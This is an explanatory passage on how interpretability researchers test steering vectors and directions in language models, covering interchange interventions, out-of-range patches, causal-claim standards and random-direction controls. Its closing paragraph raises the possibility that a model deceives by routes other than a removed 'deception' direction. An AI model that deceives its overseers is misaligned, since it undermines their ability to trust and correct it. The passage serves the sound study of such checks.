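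A single direction may be only part of what a model uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that probes trained on different datasets can find different directions for the same concept, each capturing part of a larger subspace. Identifying that subspace doesn't establish what its axes mean. If two perpendicular directions span it, rotating them together within it doesn't change the projection of any stream vector onto the subspace. A researcher who calls one axis "honesty" and the other "politeness" therefore needs further evidence to prefer those axes to any others.

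*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's written reasoning can carry a decision alongside the activations that a researcher steers. Part of the decision may therefore lie outside those activations.

Some concepts may not lie along straight lines. Suppose a model represents the months as points on a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). No single vector moves every month forward by three months. The vector from January to April is (−1, 1), but adding it to July gives (−2, 1), which is far outside the circle, instead of October. Even between January and April, the halfway point on the straight line is (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to the centre than any month.

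*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line steering with steering along a curve or surface fitted to the model's activations. The second method moves along the fitted shape and replaces the activation with the point it reaches. The researchers also run the test in reverse, optimising internal changes so that the output probabilities follow their usual path, then measuring whether the activations follow the fitted curve. This helps show whether the curve matters to the model's output or merely describes the data.

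### Values outside the normal range

Patching can produce a vector outside the normal range even when both original vectors lie inside it. Suppose the normal range contains only vectors of length 1 or less. The vectors (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both in this range, but combining the first entry of one with the second entry of the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which has a length of 1.27. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that enough patches of this kind must produce a vector outside the normal range, and finds that such vectors are common across several intervention methods.

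Such a departure doesn't by itself invalidate a result. In ordinary runs of the toy network, the first and third entries are always equal, so even the accepted patch creates a vector, (1, 0, 5), that those runs never produce. This mismatch is harmless because the output ignores the first entry. The vector (3, 2, 1) is misleading because its effect comes from the second entry, which is always zero in ordinary runs.

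Automatic checks also have to distinguish harmful interventions from harmless ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, measures how far a patched value lies from ordinary ones, relative to their usual spread. By default, it flags distances above 2 and labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. But a large effect doesn't show that a patch is harmful, since a sound patch should have one too. The distance also grows with the number of dimensions. If ordinary values follow a bell curve in 768 dimensions, a typical one lies at a distance of about √768, or 28, so a threshold of 2 makes sense only after rescaling. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tests detection methods more directly, by scoring them on interventions already known to be harmful or harmless.

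### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

To show that a direction is a variable the network itself uses, researchers need to say what the variable is and predict what changing it will do. In the causal abstraction framework, they write a small causal model of the task, match its variables to parts of the network, and test whether changing a variable in the causal model predicts the effect of changing the matching part of the network.

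For the name task, the small model could have one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name was mentioned first or second. It then outputs the other name. Take these two prompts:

- Base: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Source: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to"

The variable is "second" for the base and "first" for the source. If we put the source's value into the small model's base run, Mary becomes the repeated name and the model outputs "John". An interchange intervention makes the matching change in the network by replacing the amount of the chosen direction in the base run with its amount in the source run. The network should then also output "John". That name doesn't occur in the source prompt, so the patch can't have produced it by copying the source's answer.

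The share of such predictions that come true is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The stream direction in Wu and colleagues' experiment scored about 70%. Even a score of 100% would show only that the small model is right for the interventions tested. The score is also uninformative if the mapping between variables and the network is too flexible. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently expressive mapping can match any network to any algorithm. A single direction is much less flexible, but researchers still have to test it on prompts they didn't use to find it.

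Interchange interventions are better evidence than steering that a model ordinarily uses a direction, because they test a prediction of a specific answer and set the direction to amounts that occur in ordinary runs. They are not sufficient alone, since the misleading patch in the toy network was also an interchange intervention. The case for the stream direction in GPT-2 is strong because several kinds of evidence support it: the amount of the direction differs between the two name orders, S-inhibition heads write it, name movers read it, and exchanging it changes the answer.

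### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose a general standard based on Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. For refusal, the first question is whether an activation correlates with refusals, the second is whether changing it changes how often the model refuses, and the third is whether a different value would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. A steering result answers the second question, so it supports the claim that the vector gives control over refusal under the tested conditions. To call the vector the model's refusal variable, researchers would also need to show that it transfers to new kinds of prompts, affects refusal specifically, and combines predictably with other interventions.

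The boundary between the upper two levels is less clear in a neural network than in medicine, because researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt with one value changed and see what it would have answered, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The rerun doesn't show whether that value represented refusal, harmfulness or both, so most of the uncertainty is about what the researchers changed rather than the effect of changing it.

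In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording that could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supports. This figure is rough because Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations with human oversight, and the same model found such gaps in only 41.9% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt.

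The result also depends on how readers interpret common verbs. The study's coding rules place "encodes" at the highest level, but its checklist for other authors places it at the lowest. Interchange interventions are at the middle level in the coding rules but the highest in the checklist. The checklist's other requests avoid this problem. The researchers ask authors to name the exact quantity they measured, list the explanations they haven't ruled out, describe the prompts and settings they varied, and state which models and tasks the claim covers.

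Random directions provide a basic control for all of these interventions. To test an added vector, researchers should compare its effect with those of random vectors of the same norm, added at the same layer and positions. If the candidate were just another random draw, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of 19 random vectors. This control cannot show that the candidate represents the intended concept. To test that, researchers need to compare it with vectors for related concepts, or with vectors computed in the same way from examples that differ only in length or tone.

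Removing a random direction is a much weaker control. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for only 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length on average, so removing it changes almost nothing. A difference-in-means direction may account for far more, so removing it may do more damage simply because it takes away more. A fair comparison removes directions that account for about as much of the squared length as the candidate does.

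### A useful handle

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a vector is a variable the model itself uses. If a developer wants more formal replies, it is enough that adding the vector makes them more formal with acceptable side effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this, and say the limitation they found concerns how vectors are interpreted, not whether they work. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues took a broader pragmatic position, proposing that interpretability researchers choose measurable tasks related to their final goal and judge methods by success on those tasks.

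Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real task, which depends on what the method has found. They also accept that the precision needed varies by use, since steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge may require its individual elements.

The evidence a developer needs therefore depends on the use. A developer who uses a vector to make replies more formal needs to test it on the kinds of prompts users will send. Someone who removes a "deception" direction and concludes that the model can no longer deceive is making a much stronger claim, because it is false if the model can still deceive by any other route.
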